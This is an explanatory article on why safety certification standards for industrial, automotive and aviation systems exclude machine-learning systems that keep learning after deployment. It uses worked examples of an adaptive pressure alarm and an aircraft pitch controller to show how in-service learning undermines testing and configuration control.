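# Learning in service and its exclusion from certified safety systems

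## What it means for a deployed system to learn

A system learns in service when it changes its learned parameters using data it encounters during use. Engineers also call this online, continual or adaptive learning. Examples include a pressure alarm that recalculates the normal reading every minute and a flight controller that retunes itself after damage to a wing. In many products that contain machine learning, however, a developer trains the system beforehand, and the installed product applies the result without changing it.

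Safety certification is the process by which a regulator or an independent assessor approves equipment whose failure could hurt people. It developed around equipment that stays the same after approval. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study by Honeywell and NASA for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) stated the assumption behind certification, which is that engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before anyone operates it. At the time, adaptive systems already ran industrial plants and steered missiles, but civil aviation had none.

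### Training and weights

A neural network is a program that consists largely of numbers called weights. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result to further units. Training sets the weights. Usually, the developer feeds in an example with a known correct answer, measures the error in the output, then works backwards through the network, shifting each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. After enough examples, the error falls to a level the developer will accept.

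An assessor approving conventional software can trace a requirement to the lines of code that carry it out. Nobody writes a neural network's weights by hand, and Wilkinson and colleagues observed that assessors often cannot connect a network's structure to the requirements by inspecting it, so the developer has to demonstrate that its behaviour meets them.

Offline learning is training that ends before the trained version is approved and installed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* defines it as learning in which the model is frozen at the end of development; in online learning, the parameters keep changing with data from operation. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes the same distinction but uses the terms "learned" AI and "learning" AI. The FAA chose these terms partly because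 "online" suggests an Internet connection, which a system does not need in order to learn in service.

A neural-network fuel gauge is an example of offline learning. Fuel tanks have awkward shapes and their sensors respond unevenly, so engineers traditionally use a large multi-dimensional table to convert sensor signals to fuel levels. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how Goodrich and Barron Associates replaced the table with a neural network. They trained it on data from a detailed computer model of the fuel system, checked it against separate data, and fixed the weights. They also had to show mathematically that the network could not produce a wildly inaccurate reading between the test points. The remaining concerns were much the same as for a conventional gauge, except that someone also had to show that the updating mechanism was disabled, so that the gauge could not accidentally start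 learning again.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) limits its analysis to supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers) that finishes before the system enters service. The paper, written for a working group with members from Airbus, Renault and the French railways, calls this limit a reasonable first step.

### What an approval refers to

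Engineers who assess a safety system check two things. Validation checks that the requirements are correct and complete for the job, and verification checks that the system meets them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, notes that machine-learning developers use "validation" differently, for a step within training where they check that the model has converged. A model can pass that step and still be unfit for any safety purpose.

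Both checks need a baseline, which is the identified, recorded version of a system to which test results and approvals refer. For ordinary software, the baseline would list the source code, configuration files and hardware. For a product containing a neural network, it should also list the weights, since two copies with identical code but different weights can behave quite differently.

How much checking an assessor expects depends on what could go wrong. People rely on a safety function to prevent or limit harm, for example by closing a valve when pressure climbs too high. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, grades these functions by how reliable they must be, from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Aviation uses design assurance levels (DALs), which grade how rigorously a manufacturer must develop the software, from A, the strictest,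 to E. The FAA matches levels A to E, in order, to five classes of hazard: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effect.

Drift is a change in the operating data, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, after the developer has trained the model. ISO/IEC call the first data drift and the second concept drift. In data drift, the inputs move away from the training data, for instance when the seasons change or a technician fits a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage. In their example of concept drift, a machine must keep a minimum distance from its operator. If someone speeds up the machine, the old distance is no longer safe, although the distance sensor delivers the same kind of readings as before. Drift is the main practical reason for wanting a system to learn after installation, and how much it harms a frozen model is an empirical question with its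 own literature.

### Five things called "adaptive"

Engineers call at least five arrangements "adaptive", and an objection to one may not apply to another. An assessor benefits most from knowing whether anyone can identify the changed version of a system and test it before it enters service.

| Arrangement | What changes | What triggers the change | Can someone name and test the changed version before use? |
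|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule of settings | Which stored setting is active | The measured operating condition | Yes, every setting |
| Estimation of a physical quantity | An estimate, such as a sensor's bias | New measurements | The permitted range, yes; the exact value, no |
| Learning in service by one unit | The learned parameters in that unit | The unit's own data, continuously or on a signal | No, except for the starting version |
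| Learning shared across a fleet | The learned parameters in every unit | Pooled data from many units | Only if someone holds the update back |
| Periodic offline retraining | The model, as a new release | The developer's decision | Yes |

The fixed schedule is the mildest case. An aircraft's control software may look up one set of numbers in a table for low speed and cold air, and another for high speed and warm air. The behaviour changes in flight, but engineers worked out every entry beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues do not count this as adaptation, because the software never adjusts anything in response to its own performance. They left such controllers out of their certification analysis, reasoning that existing methods can already verify them.

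Estimating a physical quantity goes a step further. If a sensor reads two units high, for example, software can estimate that error by comparing the sensor with other instruments. Engineers don't know the estimate in advance, but they can set a safe range for it. If the estimate leaves that range, a monitor replaces it with a fixed value, such as the midpoint. Engineers must have already shown that the sudden jump to that value does no harm. This works less well when a control law depends on the estimate. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that an error within the permitted range can then make the aircraft's controls less robust, whereas in other uses it would only reduce efficiency.

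When one unit learns in service, the problem becomes general. The learned parameters are usually real numbers, so even a narrow range contains infinitely many possible values, and no programme of tests can cover them all. A second difficulty, which I suspect is less obvious to newcomers, is that a test needs an expected answer.

Wilkinson and colleagues note that if a system's internal state has evolved through learning and nobody can observe that state, it is hard to establish what the correct output of a test would be. Predicting such a system's performance requires knowing its learning history. Two units that left the factory identical will differ after a month in different plants.

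How often the parameters change also matters. Some designs update continuously, while others store revised values and switch to them only on a signal, such as a pilot's command. The second kind at least provides a point at which the new values could be checked.

The taxonomy in Wilkinson and colleagues distinguishes updates that a system calculates on board from those that it receives from elsewhere, such as a ground station. In a fleet that learns together, a central computer might combine data from thousands of units and send the resulting update to all of them. It can give each update a version number, but if the update goes out automatically, nobody has tested that version, and an error learned from a few units spreads to the rest.

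Periodic offline retraining can use the same data as learning in service, but there is a pause between collecting the data and deploying the changed model. The FAA allows a designer to record data in service, train the model further and deploy the result, provided that each new version goes through safety assurance. The product improves over the years, although no installed unit learns. Updates are slower this way, since the designer can release them only as fast as the assurance work permits.

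Estimation and learning are the hardest of these to distinguish, because even a single number can be either estimated or learned. A technician with a good reference instrument could measure a sensor's true bias, but a learned "normal level" has no such independent check because it only summarizes what the equipment has been doing recently.

### An alarm that learns

Suppose an alarm on a pressure vessel holds a learned normal level, m, and fires when the reading, x, exceeds m by 10. After each reading, m changes by 0.01(x − m), which moves it one hundredth of the way towards x. This is meant to let the alarm follow harmless changes, such as the slow ageing of a sensor, without anyone having to reset it.

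Suppose m and the pressure both start at 50, and a fault raises the pressure by 0.05 per reading. If m stays at 50, the alarm fires after about 200 readings, when the pressure reaches 60.

Now let the alarm learn. Write g for the gap between the reading and the normal level, x − m. Between one reading and the next, the rise in pressure adds 0.05 to the gap and the learning step removes one hundredth of it:

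next g = 0.99g + 0.05

The gap stops growing at 0.05/0.01 = 5, where the two effects cancel, so the alarm never fires. At reading 200 the pressure is 60, m is about 55.7, and the gap is 4.3. At reading 1,000 the pressure has doubled from its initial 50 to 100, m is about 95, and the gap is 5.

The code never changed, and the alarm could have passed a reasonable set of tests. A sudden jump from 50 to 65 sets it off at once. A rise of 0.2 per reading sets it off after about 70 readings, compared with about 50 for a fixed alarm. It misses only a steady rise of 0.1 per reading or less. A tester who tried a slow rise with the learning switched on would have found the fault, and so would anyone who did the algebra above. The algebra is simple because the alarm learns only one number, and a neural network has no equation this simple.

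Even the results of tests that the alarm passed can become wrong. After about 185 readings of the slow rise, m passes 55 and a reading of 65 no longer triggers the alarm, so the test report is wrong on that point. The same report is still correct for an identical alarm in a neighbouring plant, where the pressure has held at 50. ISO/IEC describe the general problem that, as a model goes on improving itself, its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers rigorously tested, which undermines the verification and validation.

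An ageing sensor that reads 0.05 higher each time and a vessel whose pressure really rises by 0.05 each time produce the same numbers. Whatever its learning rate, an update rule that adapts to the sensor's drift will also adapt to the real rise in pressure, unless some other source of information distinguishes the two.

The assessor arguably approved the rule for changing m, along with its starting value, and that rule is still there. The FAA moves toward this view by accepting that nobody can qualify each version of a learning system and that assurance must therefore address the learning itself. But the evidence in the file came from an alarm with m at 50, and the alarm on the vessel now has m at 95, so it is unclear what the approval still covers.

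## What industrial and automotive safety standards say

Few written rules restrict learning in service in industrial equipment, and most do so indirectly. IEC 61508 has two relevant entries in one table, and neither mentions learning. A related standard for the process industry contains an outright prohibition, but only for one kind of equipment. The most explicit restriction is a note to an example table in a technical report, which developers don't have to follow. Engineers infer the rest from requirements written for ordinary software.

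### Two entries in IEC 61508

Part 3 of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), applies to any software that forms part of a safety-related system and to software that engineers use to develop one. Annex A contains tables of techniques, each graded for SIL 1 to SIL 4. Table A.2, on software architecture, includes "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "dynamic reconfiguration".

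*Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course text by Lundteigen, explains the grades. A developer must use a mandatory technique. They must explain why if they leave out a highly recommended technique, but they can replace a recommended one with something similar without explaining why. A dash means the committee made no recommendation. "Not recommended" means the committee strongly advises against the technique, and a developer who uses it anyway should justify the decision.

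*Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from about 2018 by the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, reports that AI fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration both have a dash at SIL 1 and are "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4.

Neither entry is therefore a ban. At SIL 1, this table requires no justification from the developer. From SIL 2 upwards, the developer needs an argument that will satisfy an assessor. For a system that learns in service, that argument would have to explain why test results from one set of weights still hold after the weights change.

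The committee's 2010 table lists AI fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration among ways to keep a system working when something inside it fails. It also includes error-detecting codes, returning to an earlier good state, and graceful degradation, in which a system gives up less important functions to protect the vital ones. In this context, AI fault correction means software that diagnoses a fault and works out a remedy while the system is running. Dynamic reconfiguration means moving functions onto the parts that still work. If one of two processors burns out, for example, the software reassigns its tasks to the other.

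The committee did see some use for AI. Analog Devices quotes a passage from Part 7, which describes the techniques, according to which AI can support supervision very efficiently in "diverse channels". These are parallel paths that do the same job but are built differently, so that one mistake is less likely to make them all fail.

Engineers have since read both entries more broadly. Many take the AI entry as advice against using any AI in a safety function, even for diagnostics. On that reading, the AI entry applies equally to a frozen network and to one that keeps learning, and only the reconfiguration entry gives a particular reason to stop the learning.

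The link between reconfiguration and learning comes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In an annex, ISO/IEC consider how each entry in the IEC 61508 software tables applies to AI. For the dynamic reconfiguration entry, they give the example of an individual robot's learning, which they describe as a dynamic reconfiguration of weights. They contrast this with regular updates, which people manage through a process.

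Reassigning tasks after a breakdown is like learning in service in that a running system turns into a different one and nobody has approved the change. But software that reassigns tasks usually moves between arrangements that an engineer could list and test beforehand, while a robot's weights can take far too many values for that. If the committee advised against changes that engineers can list, it would presumably have been more worried about learned changes, which they cannot list. This is an argument by analogy, however, and does not appear in the table.

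Another entry in the same table, on stateless or limited-state design, may matter as much. In such a design, earlier inputs have little or no effect on what the software does now. ISO/IEC consider this technique inappropriate for AI elements in general. A system that learns in service is an extreme case because everything it has learned comes from earlier inputs.

### A prohibition in the process industry

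IEC 61511 adapts the general standard to the process industry, which includes refineries and chemical plants. The safety consultancy Kenexis, in *Artificial Intelligence in Safety Systems is Coming*, quotes IEC 61511's requirement that "the system does not use artificial intelligence or dynamic reconfiguration". Because this is a condition, a developer can't justify an exception to it.

The requirement that a controller neither use AI nor reconfigure itself applies to general-purpose programmable controllers that someone configures for a safety task using a language of limited variability. Such a language gives the engineer a restricted set of ready-made functions to connect, which leaves less room for mistakes than a full programming language. A plant that sets up an ordinary industrial controller to close a valve at high pressure, for example, must make sure that the controller meets this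 requirement. Lundteigen notes that IEC 61511 is tailored to using pre-certified devices, and the manufacturer of a purpose-built safety controller would normally certify it under IEC 61508, where the softer grades apply.

The exclusion also predates most of today's machine learning. Kenexis traces it to the 1996 version of ISA 84, a forerunner of the IEC standards, which ruled out AI as a way to achieve functional safety. According to Kenexis, the usual explanation is that developers do not build AI systematically and people cannot understand how it reaches its decisions, which makes it very difficult to verify and validate. This explanation gives no separate reason to object to change after installation, because a frozen network can be just as opaque as a learning one.

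### Requirements that learning would break

Some ordinary requirements are hard to reconcile with learning in service, even though they don't mention it. One is configuration management, which means recording exactly what a system consists of and controlling every change to it. The IET, a British engineering institution, regards this as essential throughout a system's life in its guidance *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), and extends it beyond hardware and software to the data and the development of the AI algorithm. If a unit rewrites its own weights, its configuration record is out of date after the first update. The unit could log each update, but this would record the changes without controlling them, and configuration management requires both.

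The IET also accepts that AI methods differ greatly from those that conventional standards recommend, and advises developers to address the difference with other safety arguments. This approach could allow the use of frozen models, but it is less clear whether any such argument could replace control over the configuration itself.

Lundteigen describes a route in IEC 61508 that lets a manufacturer use an extensive operating history to decide how much redundancy a safety function needs. Exida, which certifies safety equipment, suggests 30 million hours of operation across at least ten applications. A manufacturer with 1,000 devices in use would need about 3.4 years to collect that much, and Lundteigen warns that a hardware or software upgrade can invalidate the earlier data.

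If each device learned separately, the manufacturer could no longer simply pool the devices' operating hours. A single device would take about 3,400 years to reach 30 million hours, and its behaviour would keep changing. The route deals mainly with failure rates, so the hours might still count towards parts that learning doesn't change, such as a valve or a power supply, but they would be weak evidence about the learned behaviour.

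### Classes and usage levels in TR 5469

When ISO/IEC wrote TR 5469, the mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and a few forbade it. TR 5469 gives an example of a scheme for deciding where developers might use AI, based on how well engineers can check the technology and how much it affects safety.

The first question has three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. Existing standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, nobody yet knows of any such methods.

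One product can contain components of different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network are ordinary code and belong in Class I, while the deep-learning model itself is more likely to be Class II or III. A simple model can also be Class I if engineers set its parameters by hand or can analyse and verify the parameters after they are learned.

For the second question, ISO/IEC define six usage levels, and the notes to their table add what kind of learning is acceptable at each.

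| Usage level | Role of the AI | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | Offline only, during development |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions, e.g. diagnostics | Offline only, during development |
| B1 | A development tool only; the resulting function can decide automatically | Offline only, during development |
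| B2 | A development tool only; the resulting function cannot decide automatically | Offline only, during development |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Offline only, during development |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Online learning possible |

The restriction on learning depends on the usage level, not the class. Even a Class I model with two parameters, which any engineer could understand, may not adjust them in service at levels A to C. Opacity therefore cannot be the only reason for the restriction. The pressure alarm in the previous section is consistent with this, since it learned only one number and still failed.

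The same alarm is at level A1 if it closes a valve by itself. If engineers install a separate, fixed trip that closes the valve at 60 and keep the learning alarm only to give operators an early warning, the alarm is no longer part of the safety function. But the trip has to act less often when operators respond to the alarm, and more often when the alarm does not sound. ISO/IEC give this kind of influence, a change in the demand on a safety system, as their example of level C, where the alarm still may not learn.

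To reach level D, the engineers would have to isolate the alarm. ISO/IEC mention a sandbox, an environment in which a program cannot interfere with others, and a hypervisor, which keeps several software systems apart on one computer. Isolating the software would not be enough if operators still relied on the alarm's output to control the pressure.

Level C could exclude much of the adaptive equipment that already runs industrial plants. A self-tuning controller that holds the pressure a little less steadily after retuning will trigger the safety valve more often. If an assessor counts that controller as AI and applies the notes literally, it would have to stop tuning itself when development ends.

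ISO/IEC probably did not intend anything so strict, because TR 5469 is more lenient elsewhere. Its passage on automation concludes only that developers should consider systems that change their own behaviour "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C.

In another passage, on concept drift, ISO/IEC write that a system should ideally detect drift and adapt to it. Periodic offline retraining would satisfy both this passage and the table. These updates also bring problems, such as knowing when one is safe to install and noticing when an installation has failed. ISO/IEC want developers to plan for updates from the earliest stages of design.

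One of their warnings applies specifically to learning on live equipment. Some systems learn by exploring: they try actions partly at random and keep those that work. If such a system controls a dangerous process and nobody has disconnected it properly, its experiments are a hazard while it learns, however good the final result might be.

### How much weight the report carries

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. A developer can ignore it and still comply with IEC 61508. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, makes this point but adds that courts and other outside bodies treat both IEC standards and IEC technical reports as evidence of what the profession considers good practice. If a learning controller injured someone, its manufacturer might have to explain why it had disregarded the report's guidance.

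Ladkin's main criticism is that TR 5469 does not describe learning controllers correctly. His example is a modified F-15 that NASA flew in the early 2000s, in which an adaptive neural network helped keep the aircraft controllable when some control surfaces were unavailable. In his reading, the report treats an AI system as a store of knowledge and a conventional program that consults it and produces an output such as a prediction. The flight controller sends commands to the control surfaces, and if it learns in flight, it may also revise its own configuration. Ladkin calls this difference in outputs irreconcilable and concludes that the report's reasoning does not apply to adaptive control.

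Ladkin's claim seems too strong, because prediction is only an example in TR 5469, as he acknowledges, and he did not examine other possible outputs. He also quotes wording about an algorithm and a model, whereas the published text refers to a model and its parameters. His practical conclusion is better supported. The designer of a flight controller that learns would find little help in TR 5469, because the controller would be at level A1, where the notes rule out online learning.

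### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for vehicle electronics. According to the Analog Devices post, the standard does not mention AI, although AI already seemed widespread in new automotive technology. The post concludes that, in theory, a car developer would have to fall back on IEC 61508 and its "not recommended" rating above SIL 1.

A manufacturer could dispute this because IEC intends the general standard partly as a basis for sector standards and partly for equipment that has no sector standard, and cars have one, ISO 26262. That standard's own change management rules provide a stronger argument for the exclusion. They require a manufacturer to analyse a proposed change and decide on it before carrying it out, which is impossible when a car calculates an update on the road and applies it at once. The exclusion is again an inference, and it does not cover retraining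 at the factory, although vehicle update rules then apply.

TR 5469 names ISO 21448 as a standard that does have AI-related content. ISO 21448 deals with systems that are unsafe because they perform too poorly, even though nothing in them has broken, such as a camera system that works as designed but misses pedestrians at dusk. This fits machine learning better than a standard about malfunctions does, but whether a system may change after sale is a separate question.

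ISO has since addressed safety and AI in road vehicles directly in ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, which includes a clause on measures during operation. As a publicly available specification, it has a lower status than a full international standard.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The 2010 edition is about to be out of date. IEC put a draft of the new Part 3 to a vote between February and May 2025 and registered the final draft on 1 June 2026. According to IEC (2026), voting on the final draft closed on 13 November 2026, the same day as for Parts 1 and 7. The 61508 Association, an industry group whose members work on the revision, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date on its *Standards Development* page.

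The new edition adopts the classes from TR 5469 and calls them "software technology classes". BSI, the British standards body, published the proposed scope of Part 1 when the draft was open for comment in 2025. This scope covers Class I software, and Class II software if the developer also meets the requirements of a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover Class III software, although developers may use SILs for the hardware that runs it. BSI's corresponding line for Part 3 mentions all three classes, but its grammar leaves unclear whether Classes II and III are covered.

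This could considerably improve the position of frozen neural networks. A developer could start from a list of extra requirements to meet instead of advice not to use the technique at all. Much depends on whether the entries in Table A.2 have changed. ISO/IEC wrote in TR 5469 that both entries, on AI fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration, were under review for future editions. IEC's summary of the new Part 3 lists ten significant changes, including new requirements on regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change), but none concerns those entries. If the committee has left them unchanged, a Class II network could fall within the scope of the standard and still be "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above.

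The classes do not address learning in service. In TR 5469, the restriction on it follows from the usage level, but the draft scope refers only to classes. The restriction could still enter the standard through TS 22440. A technical specification, unlike a technical report, may contain requirements, and the draft scope makes those in TS 22440 a condition for Class II software. If the committee responsible for TS 22440 carried over the notes on offline learning as requirements, developers claiming compliance would have to follow advice they can now ignore.

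TS 22440 was still unfinished in the spring of 2026. Its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, was a committee draft with examples of application, and the comment period on it closed on 11 April. If the rest of the series is on a similar schedule, the revised IEC 61508 may appear before developers can read all of its requirements for Class II software.

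## What aviation software rules require

DO-178C, the standard for civil aircraft software that the American body RTCA published in 2011, doesn't prohibit learning in service. It has no equivalent of the IEC 61508 table that advises against AI fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration. But manufacturers must provide evidence that they have met a list of objectives, and a system that changes itself in flight can't meet several of them by the usual methods.

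US regulations require only that equipment performs its intended function and does not introduce an unacceptable hazard, so the standard isn't legally binding. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that the FAA uses advisory circulars to recognise an industry standard as one way, but not the only way, to comply with the regulations. A manufacturer could therefore propose another method for a learning system, but would have to persuade the FAA that the method was good enough.

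DO-178C also covers only part of the work. Engineers first use ARP4754A and ARP4761 to develop the system as a whole and assess how badly a failure could hurt people. That assessment determines the software's DAL and produces the requirements the software must meet. Under DO-178C, engineers then check the software against those requirements, which they assume are correct and complete.

### One requirement from design to approval

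A pitch controller raises and lowers an aircraft's nose by moving the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail. In a much simplified example, the high-level requirement might be that when the autopilot requests a pitch change of 1 degree, the aircraft must come within 0.1 degree of the requested pitch in ten computer cycles, without overshooting.

Engineers turn this into a low-level requirement, which is detailed enough to program from. In each cycle, the software measures the gap between the requested pitch and the actual pitch, and sets the elevator angle to K times the gap. On this aircraft, each degree of elevator changes the pitch by 0.2 degree per cycle, so:

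next gap = (1 − 0.2K) × gap

The engineers choose K = 2. The gap then shrinks to 60% of its size each cycle and is below 0.1 degree after five cycles. A reviewer can follow the reasoning from the high-level requirement to the number 2 and back, which engineers call traceability.

A programmer writes a few lines of code that set the command to zero if the autopilot is off, and otherwise to the gap multiplied by K. A tester then works out from the requirement that a gap of 1 degree should produce 2 degrees of elevator, and writes down this expected result before running the test. In a second test, the autopilot is off and the expected result is zero. Together, the two tests run every line and cover both outcomes of the autopilot check. Engineers confirm this with a structural coverage analysis, which looks for code that no test has run.

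Finally, the manufacturer records the exact version of every file, including the file that sets K to 2, in a configuration index. The regulator's approval applies to the versions in that index.

Now suppose the software can adjust K in flight and has moved it from 2 to 3. The chain breaks in several places:

- **Design:** The reviewer can no longer trace K to a decision, because no engineer chose 3.
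- **Test:** A gap of 1 degree now produces 3 degrees of elevator instead of the expected 2. This could be a fault or an improvement, and nobody can tell which from the test report.
- **Coverage:** The analysis still shows complete coverage, but this is misleading because the new value has added behaviour without adding any code.
- **Configuration index:** The index lists a value that the aircraft no longer uses.

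The manufacturer could try to repair the chain by rewriting the low-level requirement so that the software multiplies the gap by the stored value of K. A tester could then set K to 2 and expect 2 degrees, set it to 3 and expect 3, and the code would pass both times. All flight software contains variables that change in flight, and K would be another one.

This shows that the code multiplies correctly, but the high-level requirement is about how the aircraft moves, which depends on K. With K = 6, the code still multiplies correctly, but the nose overshoots by 0.2 degree. Rewriting the low-level requirement has only moved the break to the link between the low-level and high-level requirements.

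### The FAA study of adaptive systems

The study by Wilkinson and colleagues examined the same problem for a more realistic controller. In the first phase, NASA's Langley Research Center surveyed adaptive techniques and their hazards. In the second, a separate team at Honeywell reviewed NASA's results and looked at which DO-178C objectives an adaptive system could meet. They found adaptive systems too varied for a general answer, so they chose one example.

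One example is a flight controller that compares the aircraft's actual response with a model of the expected response and calculates better parameter values on board. Its configuration stays fixed until a trigger, such as a pilot's command, a warning from the system that monitors the aircraft's health, or a failure. Only then does it use the new values.

At the start, the team set the safety requirements that the parameters stay within ranges that guarantee stability and control, and that the control error converge to roughly zero. They also excluded techniques that seemed extremely hard to model, such as self-modifying code and genetic algorithms (which change designs at random and keep the ones that work best). The example is therefore a fairly favourable case for learning in service.

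In Appendix C, the team recorded why each DO-178C objective would be difficult to meet for this controller. The table gives five of their entries.

| Objective | What the manufacturer normally shows | Problem with the example controller |
|---|---|---|
| A-2.1 and A-2.4, develop requirements | The requirements describe everything the software does | Behaviour depends on operating history, so it is hard to write detailed requirements that cover all of it |
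| A-3.3, compatibility with the computer | The computer has enough memory and time, even in the worst case | Learned values make the worst case harder to find |
| A-6.1 and A-6.3, comply with requirements | The program gives correct outputs for normal inputs | Tests would have to cover all possible inputs and all possible learned values |
| A-7.1, correct test procedures | Each test has the right expected result | The right result is hard to predict, including while the values are still converging |
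| A-7.5 to A-7.7, structural coverage | The tests exercise the code thoroughly | Covering the code does not measure how many of the learned states the tests have covered |

Most of these difficulties come from the two problems described in the first section: a learned parameter has infinitely many possible values, and a tester may not know the correct output.

Wilkinson and colleagues note that their controller is deterministic given fully defined initial conditions, including the learned values. Two copies that start in the same state and receive the same inputs will behave identically, so randomness is not one of the team's reasons. By contrast, EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, describes AI systems on its *WG-114* page as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

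The team found the objectives for producing the executable program and installing it on its computer no harder to meet than usual. It thought the same was possibly true of the objectives for keeping separate programs from interfering with each other.

The analysis is unfinished because of limited resources, and it leaves open whether some objectives pose special difficulties. Appendix C has no entries for configuration management, although the pitch controller's outdated index suggests that this would be one of the clearest problems. In a paper for a 2026 meeting of aviation regulators, EASA listed configuration control as an element of AI assurance.

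### Proving properties instead of testing values

Engineers can't test infinitely many values of K, but they can use algebra to cover them all. Suppose the engineers restrict K in the pitch controller to values between 1.5 and 5. The factor 1 − 0.2K then lies between 0 and 0.7, so in each cycle the gap shrinks to 70% of its size or less, and it never changes sign. After ten cycles, a gap of 1 degree is at most about 0.03 degree. The controller therefore meets the high-level requirement for every K in the range, even if K changes in every cycle.

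Wilkinson and colleagues propose doing this for the whole system. Engineers would begin with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe. They would derive from it the properties the system must have, such as stability and convergence, and prove them mathematically. They would then show that the software preserves those properties. Testing would continue but no longer be the main evidence.

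For this reason, the team preferred DO-178C to its predecessor, DO-178B, which it considered inadequate for adaptive systems. DO-178C has supplements on model-based development, in which engineers describe a system's behaviour in a form they can analyse, and on formal methods, which can prove that a program has some property for all inputs. A manufacturer can use these methods to partly replace tests with analysis.

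Their proposal would also require engineers to specify when the adaptation may operate, what range each learned value must stay within, and what the system does if a value leaves that range. The system would have to switch smoothly between fixed and adaptive control.

The team also requires that the controller not learn from noise. In smooth, level flight, the controls barely move, so the data contain little information about how the aircraft responds to them. A controller that kept learning during such flight could drift away from a good solution. The team suggests letting it learn only when the commands and responses are large enough to be informative.

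The team expected these methods to fit within the existing regulatory framework without a major change, but the report's list of missing techniques makes this optimism harder to accept. At the time, nobody knew how to divide the learned states into a manageable number of classes for verification, or how to measure what share of them an analysis had covered. The team thought formal proofs could replace some coverage tests, but not the most demanding coverage measure, which DO-178C requires at level A.

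The proposal also depends heavily on software tools. A manufacturer qualifies a tool to show that it can rely on the tool's results. According to the main text, the rules for doing this don't need to be amended, but Appendix C reports difficulty in qualifying tools that generate adaptive code and tools meant to simulate the complete behaviour of an evolving system. A manufacturer could therefore end up with a proof that it can't use for certification.

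Even a valid proof applies only to the aircraft the engineers assumed. The pitch calculation assumed that each degree of elevator changes the pitch by 0.2 degree per cycle. If damage to the tail reduces this to 0.02, the gap shrinks by only a tenth in each cycle, even with K at 5, the top of the permitted range. After ten cycles, about 0.35 degree remains and the controller has failed its requirement.

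K = 15 would be enough for the damaged aircraft, but on an undamaged one it would make the gap double and reverse direction every cycle. So a range that is safe for the undamaged aircraft excludes the values that would help after the damage, when learning would be most useful.

Wilkinson and colleagues recognise this problem in controllers that adjust their own parameters directly. They say limiting the parameters or providing a backup to return to may be infeasible, in which case the safety argument may depend entirely on analysis done before deployment. Some control methods have mathematical guarantees, and researchers have tested adaptive controllers in flight, but the guarantees depend on assumptions about the aircraft.

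The study is research sponsored by the FAA, but a notice at the front states that it is not FAA policy and that its findings do not necessarily represent the agency's views. A manufacturer could use the study's arguments, but could not claim approval by following its method.

### Parameter data items and user-modifiable software

Two parts of DO-178C come closest to accommodating learning in service. Both deal with software that someone can change without rewriting the whole program.

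A parameter data item is a set of values that influences how a program behaves without changing its code. The manufacturer manages these values separately from the code. For example, it could install the same pitch controller on two types of aircraft, with K = 2 in one parameter file and K = 3 in the other. Objective A-5.8 requires each file to be correct and complete, and A-5.9 requires the manufacturer to verify its contents.

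This works because the file exists before installation, so engineers can identify it, check it and record its version. When a controller learns in service, its values change without those steps. Proving that the code works for every K from 1.5 to 5 would not meet A-5.8, because someone would still have to show that the file contains the right K for that aircraft.

Parameter data items are better suited to periodic offline retraining. A developer could put the retrained weights in a new file, verify it and release it under a new version number without changing the program's code. This would preserve the configuration record, but the FAA points out that engineers cannot trace thousands of weights to higher-level requirements. It considers existing software guidance inadequate even for a network that stays fixed.

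User-modifiable software is a part of the program that an airline may change without asking the regulator to review each change. For example, an airline might choose which engine readings appear in its maintenance reports. During the original certification, the manufacturer must set the limits of what the airline may modify. It must also protect the rest of the software from interference. The airline is then responsible for verifying and recording its changes.

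A learning flight controller does not fit this arrangement. DO-178C allows user modification only where the changes cannot compromise safety, but the controller's changes are meant to affect how the aircraft flies. The arrangement also relies on the airline to decide on each change and take responsibility for it. When the controller changes K by itself, nobody at the airline has decided on the change or checked the result.

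A designer could perhaps confine learning to a part that has no effect on safety, such as a program that learns which maintenance reports staff read most often. This would resemble usage level D in TR 5469, where the AI can learn because it is outside the safety function, but it would not help a designer who wants the safety function itself to learn.

### Current limits in Europe and the United States

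EASA sets the clearest limit on learning in service. According to Waller in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on 6 March 2024. That issue covers "offline learning processes where the model is 'frozen' at the time of approval" and excludes online learning.

EASA also limits how critical a machine-learning component may be. At first, it will not accept components containing items at DAL A or B, because experience is limited and it does not yet have accepted ways of meeting some objectives at the highest levels. For unsupervised learning, where the training examples have no known answers, it will start with DAL D. EASA would therefore currently reject a neural network at DAL A even if its weights were frozen.

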